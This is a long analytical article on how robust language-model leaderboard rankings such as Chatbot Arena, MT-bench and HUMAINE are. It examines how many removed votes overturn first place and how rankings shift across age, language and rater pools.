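Searches of this kind judge votes one at a time, so they can miss small sets of votes that have a large effect together although none stands out alone. Statisticians call this masking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can prove a ranking fragile but can't prove it robust. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents an improved search method that can handle millions of observations on a single processor thread, so some of these counts may fall.

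### Requiring a clear difference

A leaderboard that shows intervals doesn't treat a tiny lead as a real one, but removing votes can still change which models are in first place. Huang and colleagues repeated their test with ranks based on overlapping intervals, so that models too close to separate share a place. They counted any model joining or leaving the group in first place as a change. Changing the group took 29 removals on Chatbot Arena, 125 on Vision Arena and 160 on WebDev Arena, and still took 92 on MT-bench.

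Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition, which requires the lower-ranked model to overtake the other with no overlap between their intervals. On each leaderboard, they applied it to the pair of neighbouring models closest to meeting it. On Chatbot Arena, these models ranked 22nd and 23rd. Removing 2 votes was enough to swap them, but separating their intervals as well required removing 19.

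Oyarhoseini and colleagues report that separation takes about 13 times as many changes on average across the data sets, which matches their counts for reversed votes. For removed votes, the ratio ranged from about 5 on MT-bench to 114 on WebDev Arena, where the search may again have been far from the minimum. On the tennis data, removing as much as 5% of the matches did not produce separation.

The new order isn't statistically significant in the usual sense, even when the intervals don't overlap. The formula for the intervals is valid only if the votes are a random sample, but these were selected by their outcome.

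### Chosen votes and random votes

Removing votes at random has far less effect. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of each data set, 100 times. First place never changed in eight of the nine data sets. In the ninth, Chatbot Arena, where 1% is about 575 votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials. With 0.1% removed, it stayed first in 97 of 100.

A random set contains votes on both sides, and their effects mostly cancel. In the worked example, removing 11 votes at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of putting B first.

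The 77 trials also show that the top two models were effectively tied. Randomly removing 1% of the votes typically shifts the gap between two models' scores by a tenth of its standard error. Because this changed the leader in 23% of the trials, the gap must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. A bootstrap of the same votes would put the runner-up first about 47% of the time. An ordinary confidence interval would have shown the tie without any search for influential votes.

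Oyarhoseini and colleagues found the same contrast across the whole Chatbot Arena ranking. They measured it with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. Changing thirty random votes left τ close to 1. Removing the thirty most damaging votes that the search could find lowered τ to about 0.994, and reversing the thirty most damaging lowered it to about 0.985. These figures correspond to about 6 and 15 swapped pairs among the 2,016 pairs that 64 models form, less than 1% in both cases.

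A lead that disappears when a few votes are removed isn't always due to chance. Suppose that only two models compete and the leader's margin, its share of the votes minus its rival's, is twice its standard error. With N votes that margin is about 2/√N, so removing about 2√N of the leader's wins creates a tie. That is 200 of 10,000 votes, or 2%, but 2,000 of a million, or 0.2%. Broderick and colleagues show that the same holds much more generally. Standard errors shrink as data accumulate, but the share of the data that must be removed to overturn a result depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between individual data points, and that ratio settles at a fixed value. A lead on a large leaderboard can therefore be very unlikely to be due to chance and still depend on less than 1% of the votes.

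It would help to know how much influence the most influential set of votes normally has. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) develops a test for linear regression of whether a set has more influence than chance would produce. The test splits the data into blocks, finds the most influential set in each, and estimates from these how large the maximum influence should be under ordinary sampling. Bradley–Terry scores would need their own version. Extreme outliers are probably less of a concern there than in the Mexican trial, because a vote can only be a win, a loss or a tie, while one household's profits can be enormous.

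### Why MT-bench was harder to overturn

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it has expert raters and carefully designed questions. The evidence suggests that the questions and the models matter more than the raters. If expert raters were the main reason, changing who votes could make leaderboards more robust.

Huang and colleagues also tested votes from an AI judge, without human experts, on both Chatbot Arena and MT-bench. Changing first place took 1.7% of the judge's votes on MT-bench but only 0.02% on Chatbot Arena. Overturning the tennis ranking, which involves no raters, took 2.2% of the matches.

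MT-bench also compares only six models, against 64 in the Chatbot Arena data. This affects the percentages because a vote between two models below the top two counts in the total but usually has little effect on the gap at the top. If every pair were compared equally often, 60% of the votes on a six-model board would involve at least one of the top two, compared with 6% on a 64-model board. The number of models therefore accounts for a factor of about ten in the nearly 800-fold difference between the percentages.

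Most of the rest probably comes from the gap between the leading models. In the earlier analysis without ties, MT-bench's leader, GPT-4, won 63% of its direct comparisons with second-placed Claude-v1, while the Chatbot Arena leader won 55% against its runner-up. Huang and colleagues also widened the gap on Chatbot Arena by deleting every vote that involved one of the two leading GPT-4 versions. Changing first place then took 38 votes instead of 2. When they deleted the models in second to fifth place instead, it took 63. In both cases, the remaining votes came from the same crowd, who asked their own questions.

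The gaps on MT-bench may be wide partly because its questions were designed. Huang and colleagues note that the questions test reasoning and mathematics, where one answer is more often clearly better, and that MT-bench had far fewer ties. But if a benchmark included two nearly identical versions of GPT-4, its first place would probably be fragile no matter who judged it.

### Whether a few votes can stand for a group of people

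Broderick and colleagues developed their test partly because the people in a study always differ from the people a policy will affect. They advise researchers to keep results that fail the test, but to treat them as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations. In MIT News, Broderick similarly warns that a top leaderboard rank that depends on two or three votes doesn't guarantee that the model will consistently do better in use. This warning is sound for the Chatbot Arena data, because the top model was barely ahead.

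The search doesn't show that a realistic change of raters would reverse the order, because it selects votes by their outcome, here those against GPT-4-0125-preview, whereas members of any real group vote both ways. In the worked example, programmers preferred A to B by 35 to 15, so removing all 50 of their votes reduces A's net lead by only 20. Removing 20 hand-picked votes for A would have the same effect.

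Passing the test doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either, because the mix of raters can change by much more than a few percent. In the worked example, overturning A's lead takes 11 of 300 votes, or 3.7%, a larger share than for any ranking in the table of results. But A still loses its lead when the programmers' share of the votes on A and B falls from 50% to 30%. Whether a change like that would matter on a real leaderboard depends on how much groups of voters disagree, and measuring that requires information about who cast each vote.

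## How rankings differ between groups of people in surveys and public votes

Two large surveys asked people to compare language models and recorded who those people were. In both, the models' rankings differed between groups. Many of the reported differences are small enough to be due to chance in groups of that size, but the differences by age are harder to explain by chance.

### PRISM: 1,500 people in late 2023

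For the earlier survey, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. About 300 came from the UK and 300 from the US, in samples meant to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues divided the other places about evenly among the regions of the world.

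Each participant held up to six conversations: two on any topic they chose, two on a topic tied to their values, and two on a controversial topic. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into wins and losses, counting close ratings as ties. They then used Pairwise Rank Centrality, which is based on a random walk between models. At each step, the walker picks a rival of the current model at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the rival won. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. If the results follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, that share is proportional to exp(θ),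 so the two methods give the same order.

Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in free conversation, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

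These are some of the largest moves among 21 models and several regions, and the largest of many noisy numbers will be large even if the regions don't really differ. Kirk and colleagues measured the noise by drawing 100 participants at random, scoring the models, and repeating this 1,000 times. The top ten models came out fairly even, which isn't surprising because 100 people supply only about 100 ratings per model. The regions outside the UK and US had about 900 participants combined, so each of their rankings rests on a few hundred people at most. A seven-place move in a group that small could be mostly luck.

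Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, found the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how the whole sample had rated it. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the whole sample liked less.

The next samples of 100 people included only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. The all-male samples tended to make worse choices for the full US sample than representative samples did, and people outside the sampled group were generally worse off. The all-white samples, however, appeared to make slightly better choices than representative samples for the US sample as a whole but worse choices for everyone who wasn't white, so a higher average can hide a loss for a minority.

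No single model could have been most people's favourite. The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25% by chance.

### HUMAINE: 23,404 people and 28 models

The second survey is much larger and covers more recent models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid 23,404 people in the UK and US to compare 28 models for a leaderboard called HUMAINE. They recruited from 22 groups, or strata, made up of three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK.

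Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to both models at once. They then picked the better model, or a tie, on four specific qualities and overall. The 119,890 judgements come from about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per person, so repeat votes from the same people are much less of a problem than on Arena. One comparison can count towards several strata, because each participant has an age and an ethnicity and may have a party affiliation. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

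Petrova and colleagues ran a separate tournament for each group of raters. A rating system called TrueSkill picked the pairs whose result was hardest to predict from the votes so far. This reduces the number of votes needed, but it means the groups judged different mixes of pairs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall after weighting to the census, with a 95.6% probability of being best. To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues averaged the number of places between each model's rank in a group and its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by political affiliation and 1.3 by ethnicity.

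The clearest example is Mistral's Magistral Medium, which ranked first among US adults under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people and came first in the older group in both countries. The 95.6% therefore describes the population average, and a company whose customers are mostly young Americans could reasonably have picked a different model.

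All three authors work for Prolific, which sells AI developers and researchers access to its participants and so benefits from a finding that self-selected voters give a misleading picture. This is a reason to check the numbers, which others can do because Prolific has published the votes. The two surveys are also not entirely separate, since PRISM's participants came from Prolific too and Kirk and colleagues thank Gordon for advice.

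Prolific keeps the leaderboard running as new models come out. According to Prolific's *Product Updates*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in December 2025, and age was still the largest source of disagreement. The top models did about equally well with every group, but others varied considerably. In November 2026, the leaderboard covered 27 models and still used 22 demographic groups, according to Prolific's *Leaderboards* page.

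### How much of a rank shift is noise

The mean shift of 2.8 places should be compared with the shift that chance alone would produce. Even if every group had exactly the same preferences, small samples would put the models in slightly different orders. Because the measure ignores the direction of each move, random moves up and down wouldn't cancel out, and the average shift would be above zero.

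The size of this effect depends on how close together the models are. In a stratum with 2,200 comparisons of 28 models, each model takes part in about 157, which gives its score a standard error of about 28 points on the chess scale. If all groups agreed perfectly and neighbouring models were 10 points apart, ranking each stratum from its own votes would still move the models by about two places on average. With 20 points between neighbours, they would move by about one place. Petrova and colleagues found many of the lower-ranked models statistically indistinguishable, so the 10-point gap may be more realistic for much of the table.

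They didn't rank each group from its own votes alone, however. Their statistical model uses partial pooling, which pulls each group's scores towards the overall scores. For a given rater, language model i has the score

θᵢ + (uᵢ,age + uᵢ,ethnicity + uᵢ,politics) / √3

Here θᵢ is the score common to all raters, and each u is an adjustment for a group the rater belongs to. The adjustments for age have a typical size τ, and ethnicity and politics each have their own τ. Fitting the model estimates each τ from the data, starting from an assumption that it is small, about 0.08 on average. An adjustment of that size would turn an even contest into about 52 to 48.

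Pooling reduces the effect of noise by requiring strong evidence for large adjustments. The fit keeps roughly a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of the difference seen in a group's own votes, where τ is the typical size of real differences and s is the standard error of the observed difference. The fit therefore keeps half of the observed difference if τ equals s, and a fifth if τ is half of s. If the groups hardly differ, τ is close to zero and each group's ranking moves towards the overall one.

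So the 2.8 places should contain less noise than the ladder example suggests. Some noise remains because pooling shrinks differences in scores, while the published measure uses ranks. A difference that has shrunk to two points can still swap two models that are one point apart. Pooling can also hide real differences by pulling the scores of a group with unusual tastes towards everyone else's.

The strata are similar in size, so before pooling, chance should affect the shifts for age, ethnicity and politics about equally. Even if the whole 1.3-place shift for ethnicity were noise, noise of that size would explain only half of the shift for age. This isn't proof, because a larger τ for age preserves more noise as well as more signal. But Magistral also fell with age in both countries, which had different participants. A real age difference is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain.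 The shifts for ethnicity and politics might be mostly noise.

One check would come close to settling the matter, which is to shuffle the group labels and recompute the shift. For age, it would go like this:

1. Leave every comparison and its result unchanged.
2. Among people in the same country who judged the same pair of models, shuffle the age labels at random. This breaks any link between age and preference but keeps each age group's mix of pairs, which the separate tournaments made unequal.
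3. Refit the whole statistical model, including the pooling, and recompute the mean rank shift.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or so.

The average shift across the shuffles estimates how much comes from noise. The age effect would be secure if that average were 1 place and hardly any shuffle reached 2.8. If the average were 2.5, most of the reported shift would be noise from the limited sample size. Petrova and colleagues don't report such a check, and nobody else appears to have published one, although the data are public.

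"The State of HUMAINE", a follow-up note on Prolific's *Writing* page, reports that demographics explain about 1% of people's judgements, which suggests a real but small effect. This is consistent with a model falling from second place to tenth, because small differences in votes can move a model several places. If the 1% refers to the variance of individual votes, it corresponds to a typical group difference of about 5 percentage points in how often one model beats another. A shift from 50–50 to 55–45 equals 35 points on the chess scale. Where models are 10 points apart, that moves a model three or four places.

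A person's age is a very weak predictor of which answer they will prefer, but changing the age mix of a whole pool of raters can still reorder a leaderboard where many models have similar scores. This may make little practical difference to a user, because models that swap places this easily are nearly equal.

### What Arena's votes show about language

Arena's public data record the language of each prompt but not voters' ages or nationalities. Two teams have used the prompt language to look for group differences in the release of about 140,000 votes that Neuhof and Benjamini also analysed.

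Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) ranked 52 models separately for each language and language family in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one family to another. Grok-4, third overall, came last in the ranking based on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

A group could have as few as 50 votes, but linking 52 models through direct comparisons takes at least 51. With fewer, some of the order has no basis in the data. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that some language groups have too few comparisons for a meaningful full ranking, and give an example from Italian creative writing.

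Moondra and colleagues also treat a wide spread of scores within a language as a sign that its speakers agree, but small groups can produce wide spreads without agreement. For example, if a model wins all three of its votes in a language, maximum likelihood pushes its score up without limit. They also compared the languages with randomly formed groups, which had much narrower spreads. This comparison resembles the shuffling check and is good evidence of a language effect, provided the random groups were as small as the language groups. Their finding that a language's own ranking predicted its votes better than the overall ranking did is weaker evidence, because they tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it, which favours the more specialised one.

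Two of their other figures make disagreement look greater than it is. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that for each such vote another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. The figure would be the same if voters in every language split 64 to 36 on every pair of models, with no differences between groups. They also say that a 50-point gap on Arena's site gives the better model only a 53% chance of winning. Their conversion treats a 400-point gap as a 73% chance. On the chess scale, where 400 points means ten-to-one odds, a 50-point gap means a 57% chance.

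Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) used larger groups in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, which proposes replacing a single ranking with a weighted mix of models. They kept 23 models and the four most common languages, with 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. For each pair of models, they calculated how likely two randomly drawn groups were to prefer different models. This reversal rate was 42% to 47% for the five pairs with the most disagreement.

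The rate measures how evenly a pair's votes are divided between languages that favour one model and languages that favour the other. It doesn't measure how strong the preference is within either group, so it is less informative than it looks. The published formula excludes drawing the same language twice, but the published numbers match a calculation that includes it. That calculation gives a rate of 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the pair's votes that come from languages favouring the first model, so the rate cannot exceed 50%.

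The split between languages is itself unreliable. For the pair at the top of the list, English speakers favoured Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Chinese, Polish and Russian speakers favoured Gemini. This comparison is based on 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. Even if two models were equally good in every language, English would be alone on one side about one time in eight. Among 253 pairs, several such splits are bound to appear by chance.

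Khalaf and colleagues report another, more persuasive result. They chose a mix of models to protect whichever language group was worst served, then tested it on votes they had held back. The worst-served group did better than with a mix chosen for the average voter. This suggests that the language differences were not pure noise, since a mix built around noise would be unlikely to help on new votes. Part of the gain may have come from spreading the choice over several models, which also reduced overfitting.

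The votes support some differences by language, but not the large rank changes in languages with few votes. Russian has about 300 votes per model in this analysis, which is enough to detect a gap of about 60 points but not to determine the order of closely ranked models.

### Raters who become harder to please

Even when the raters stay the same, their standards for a good answer can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a change in 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions never changed, so any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

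The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024. The rise was almost as large after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

It could still have come from fussier people joining the site. Arena's log gives each voter a code based on their network address, so Chen and colleagues could follow the same voters over time.

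| Comparison on unchanged pairs of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad", percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| First votes of newcomers, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The voters who stayed became harsher, and later newcomers had higher standards than earlier ones. A whole household or office can share a network address, so "same voter" is approximate, but that probably wouldn't create a steady rise.

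From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of clear wins showed no trend, with a 95% interval for the change over the whole period of about 2 points either way. Voters rejected more answers but kept preferring the same models. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and then partly recovered. These shares are averages, so they could also hide opposite changes in different pairs of models.

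Rising standards can still affect scores if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two-thirds of the clear votes, but the share of clear votes falls from 70% to 56%, roughly the change that Chen and colleagues' trend implies for 2024. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 points to 66. It stays ahead, but a model tested mostly in the earlier period would appear to have a bigger lead than an equally good one tested later, which could change the order of closely matched models. Leaving out these votes, as Moondra and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

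These data end in August 2024, before many of today's users had tried a chatbot. It is unknown whether standards have kept rising at the same pace.

### Different tastes or different questions

Two groups may rank models differently because they have different tastes or because they ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 is poor on that topic. GPT-4 would rank lower among men, even if men and women would judge any given answer the same way.

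Young and older people can rank two models differently even if they have the same preferences on each topic, because they may ask about a different mix of topics. The arithmetic is the same as for the mix of programmers and other voters, with topics in place of groups of people. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time on technology and 45% of the time on everything else, among both young and older people. If technology makes up 60% of young people's questions, A wins 54% of their votes. If it makes up 20% of older people's questions, A wins 48% of theirs. Giving both groups the same mix of topics, say 40% technology, removes the difference and leaves A with 51% in each.

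PRISM shows that different groups of people tend to ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, then tested whether each topic was more common in some groups than in others. Of the links they tested between topics and personal characteristics, 11% were significant at the 99% confidence level, when chance alone would give about 1%. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender than men did. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

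But topics don't appear to account for everything. Most clusters of similar messages came from a broad mix of people. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the question was the same. This is suggestive, but the numbers are tiny. The models also wrote new answers for each person, so people who asked the same question weren't necessarily judging the same text.

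HUMAINE has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because participants picked their own subjects. Health was the most common, at 13% of conversations, followed by sport and technology. The statistical model has terms for age, ethnicity and politics but none for topic, so a difference in what older people asked about would show up as an age effect. Magistral's fall among the over-55s may reflect their taste in answers, their choice of subjects or both. Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label each conversation by task and subject, so it should be possible to compare age groups on the same mix of topics and see how much of the 2.8-place shift remains.

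Rankings may also differ between languages because models perform better in some languages than in others. A model that writes clumsy Arabic will lose votes in Arabic whatever its readers' tastes, and an English speaker who also reads Arabic would presumably rate it lower too.

Anyone who wants to correct a ranking has reason to ask why groups rank models differently. A school choosing a homework helper for teenagers can use a ranking from teenagers without knowing why it differs from adults' ranking, as long as those teenagers asked questions similar to its students'. Adults' votes are easier to collect, and the school could use their votes on homework questions if the rankings differ because the two groups ask about different topics, but it needs teenagers' votes if the groups prefer different kinds of answers. Separating the two causes properly requires different people to judge the same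 answers.

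## What happens when two pools of raters judge the same answers

If two groups judge the same answers to the same questions, any difference between their rankings must come from the raters or from chance, not from the prompts' topics or languages. HUMAINE doesn't allow this comparison, because Petrova and colleagues had each participant hold their own conversations.

Few data sets allow this comparison. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried four and could use only two. In PRISM, only one person rates the answers in each conversation. Nvidia released the HelpSteer2 ratings as combined scores, with no record of who gave them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual ratings, but comparing pools also requires knowing which pool each rater belongs to. A newer data set, Community Alignment, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. According to *Cultivating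 Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), its creators deliberately generated answers that differ from one another, which suits the study of people's tastes better than the ranking of models.

### Different votes, same ranking

MultiPref, the larger of Jha's two data sets, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. Experts needed a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the two pools had 227 members in total, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). The other data set is MT-bench, whose first place was also the hardest to overturn by removing votes. Jha compared the judgments of that benchmark's own authors with those of the experts they had recruited.

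The two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed half the time, which left those items without an expert majority. Jha therefore measured disagreement between the pools only on items where each pool was unanimous.

| | MultiPref | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Experts, crowdworkers | Authors, recruited experts |
| Items with both pools unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Different verdicts, counting ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
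| Opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Ranking the models on all 10,461 comparisons requires a rule for divided pools. Three of the four rules Jha tried gave the same order as the unanimous items alone. The fourth, which preferred the first answer to a tie and a tie to the second answer, changed the rank of four of the six models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, in which the second answer won 1.78 times as often as the first.

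The pools can disagree about many answers and still agree on the ranking because their disagreements largely cancel out. Suppose two pools name opposite winners in 9.2% of a model's comparisons. If the second pool picks the model in half of those, its win rate is the same with both pools. If the second pool picks it in 60% of them, its win rate is 9.2% × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.8 points higher with that pool.

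Disagreements between the two pools don't cancel out when someone uses the individual verdicts, for instance to check an AI judge. Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

### Disagreement within a pool

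Two pools drawn from the same population would also disagree, so the 9.2% doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers have different tastes. Suppose that on every item, 80% of experts and 80% of crowdworkers prefer the same answer, and the rest prefer the other. All four raters then agree with probability 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 41.1%. The two experts choose one answer and the two crowdworkers choose the other with probability 2 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 5.1%. Among items where each pool is unanimous, the pools would therefore pick opposite winners 5.1/(41.1 + 5.1) = 11% of the time, slightly more than the 9.2% Jha found. This calculation ignores ties.

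*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides a baseline from MT-bench, where two human raters agreed 81% to 82% of the time when neither called a tie. With ties included, the paper's figures imply that two raters named opposite winners in 12% to 13% of comparisons and gave different verdicts in 33% to 37%. Jha's figures for authors against experts are below both ranges, probably in part because unanimous items are easier. They are no evidence, though, that the two pools differed more than any two raters did.

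MultiPref lacks a baseline figure for how often one expert disagrees with one crowdworker, which could be compared with the 50.1% for two experts. Much of the disagreement is probably a matter of personal taste. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of MultiPref comparisons that divided the raters and found that the length of the answers played a part in 38% and their formatting in 20%. Some raters in a pool may like short answers while others in the same pool like long ones. A ranking can change between pools only if one pool favors some trait, such as brevity, more than the other does.

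### How size and spacing affect the ranking

Six models with large gaps between them could keep their order even if the two pools had different tastes. Jha used the change in each model's win rate between the expert and crowd verdicts to estimate how likely this was. The changes ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains more on the upper one than the gap between them. If the models' shifts are independent, the difference between two shifts has a standard deviation √2 times as large, which Jha puts at 2.6 points. If the shifts are also normally distributed, the chance of a swap is

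p = Φ(−gap / 2.6)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The closest pair on MultiPref was 0.8 points apart, which gives Φ(−0.31) = 0.38. Models need to be about 4.3 points apart for the chance to fall to 5%.

For a leaderboard of K evenly spaced models, Jha's figures match the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1), which is the chance that at least one of the K − 1 neighbouring pairs swaps. The models in the table span the same 20.1 points as the six in MultiPref. The last column is the sum of the swap probabilities for all pairs, including those that aren't neighbours.

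| Models | Gap, points | Chance that a given neighbouring pair swaps | Chance that at least one model moves | Expected pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 6% | 0.28 | 0.3 of 15 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 20% | 0.86 | 2 of 45 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 34% | 0.9997 | 13 of 190 |

With 20 models, the ranking is nearly certain to change, but a single swap counts as a change, and about 93% of pairs would keep their order. The top position is less secure, since the runner-up alone would overtake the leader about a third of the time.

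Arena's leading models are closer together than the top two on this 20-model board. In November 2026, Arena's top two were seven points apart, which is a difference in win rate of at most 1 percentage point. If changing the pool of raters had the same effect there as in MultiPref, the two models would swap places at least 35% of the time.

### Is the extrapolation sound?

Jha's main evidence for the extrapolation is a bootstrap on six models. Jha redrew the MultiPref items, ranked the models again with each pool's verdicts, and found that the two rankings differed in 28.2% of redrawings, close to the formula's 28.1%. The match is a coincidence, because the formula assumes equal gaps of 4.0 points between neighbouring models, while the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. With the real gaps, the formula gives 62%. It could hardly give 28%, since the closest pair alone has a 38% chance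 of swapping. The bootstrap also measures something different from the formula, because it varies only the items and keeps the shifts that these six models happened to have.

The formula also treats neighbouring pairs as independent, although they share a model. If a model drops, it becomes more likely to swap with the one below and less likely to swap with the one above. This spreads swaps over more of the possible outcomes and raises the 0.62 to about 0.69. The other simplification is to assume equal gaps, which give the lowest risk for a given range of win rates. If the 1.9 points is right, both simplifications make the table's probabilities too low.

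That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only six shifts. Its 95% interval is roughly 1.2 to 4.7 points, even if the shifts are independent and normally distributed. The figure also includes sampling noise, which makes the effect of the pool look larger than it is.

Each model appears in about 3,490 comparisons. If a tie counts as half a win, the disagreement rates on all items imply that switching pools typically changes a model's result on one comparison by 0.35 to 0.58 of a win. The range reflects two rules for divided pools, because Jha describes the choice inconsistently. Dividing by √3,490 gives 0.6 to 1.0 points of noise from the items in each model's shift. Variances add, so removing this noise from the 1.9 points leaves between √(1.9² − 1.0²) = 1.6 and √(1.9² − 0.6²) = 1.8.

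Noise from the raters could matter more. The 227 people made about 184 judgements each, so the pools contain far fewer independent opinions than votes. If the pools are equal in size and people in the same pool typically differ by 10 points in how often they favour a given model, chance differences in who joined each pool would add 10 × √(2/113) = 1.3 points of noise. That would leave a real pool effect of about 1 point. With that effect, Jha's formula gives a 0.01 chance of any change in ranking among six models, 0.41 among ten and 0.99 among 20. The conclusion for large leaderboards still holds, but the one for ten models depends on how much individual raters differ.

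In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated eight systems that generate emotional text. A test that treated the items as the sample found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of systems, while a test that treated the annotators as the sample found none. Three people are too few to detect much, so the systems may still differ, but the first test couldn't show that other annotators would agree. In MultiPref, comparing random halves of the crowd pool with each other would directly measure the noise from both raters and items.

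When the raters change, the shifts in different models' win rates may not be independent. Chiang and colleagues had two experts, both graduate students, re-judge a sample of Arena battles and check the facts with a search engine. GPT-4-Turbo had won 81.2% of the original votes against Llama-2-13B, and it won 89.4% and 86.9% of the two experts' votes. Its win rate against GPT-3.5 rose from 76.3% to 82.5% and 89.4%. If careful raters consistently favour stronger models, they may widen the gaps in win rates considerably without changing the order. But the second expert's votes implied that Llama was slightly better than GPT-3.5, the reverse of the crowd's order, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

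### Ten systems in machine translation

In an older study of translation, *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same translations from 0 to 6. Each pool's ratings ranked ten "systems" per language pair, including two or three human translators. From English to German, four of the ten had different ranks in the two pools, and none moved more than two places. From Chinese to English, eight of the ten had different ranks. One machine system fell from first place among the crowdworkers to seventh among the professionals, while a human translation rose from seventh to second.

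Both rankings changed, as the 0.86 for ten models suggested, but some of the moves could be chance, because the crowdworkers' scores for their top eight Chinese-to-English systems were within 0.12 points of each other and the professional pool had only six members. The rise of the human translations is less likely to be chance, because the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs, while the crowdworkers did so in neither. The shifts were therefore related to whether the translator was a human or a machine, which doesn't fit the assumption that shifts are independent.

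A larger test could use existing data on news summaries. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had five crowdworkers and three experts score the same summaries from 16 models. The two groups' average scores for individual summaries were almost uncorrelated. The paper reports model scores from the experts only, but the researchers released all the ratings, so anyone could check whether the crowdworkers' scores would rank the models differently.

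### Skill is not age or politics

The pools in these studies differ in skill and recruitment, and sometimes in how long they spent on each answer. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between crowd and experts to crowd mistakes, such as missing a factual error. People who run a leaderboard might reasonably prefer the experts' votes for that reason, but they have no such reason to prefer one age group's taste to another's. The size of an expert–crowd difference is also little help in estimating the size of an age difference.

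Experts and other raters can also differ in taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by human writers and AI. When the AI worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the quality of the human writing, while the others preferred the AI's. The two pools would therefore rank human and AI writers in opposite orders.

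The closest study that compares demographic pools is about politics. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers' political slant. Republicans saw a stronger leftward slant than Democrats did, but the two groups agreed on at least part of the ranking, since both placed xAI's models as the second most left-leaning of eight companies' models. However, the raters were judging slant, and two people who agree that an answer leans left may disagree about whether they like it.

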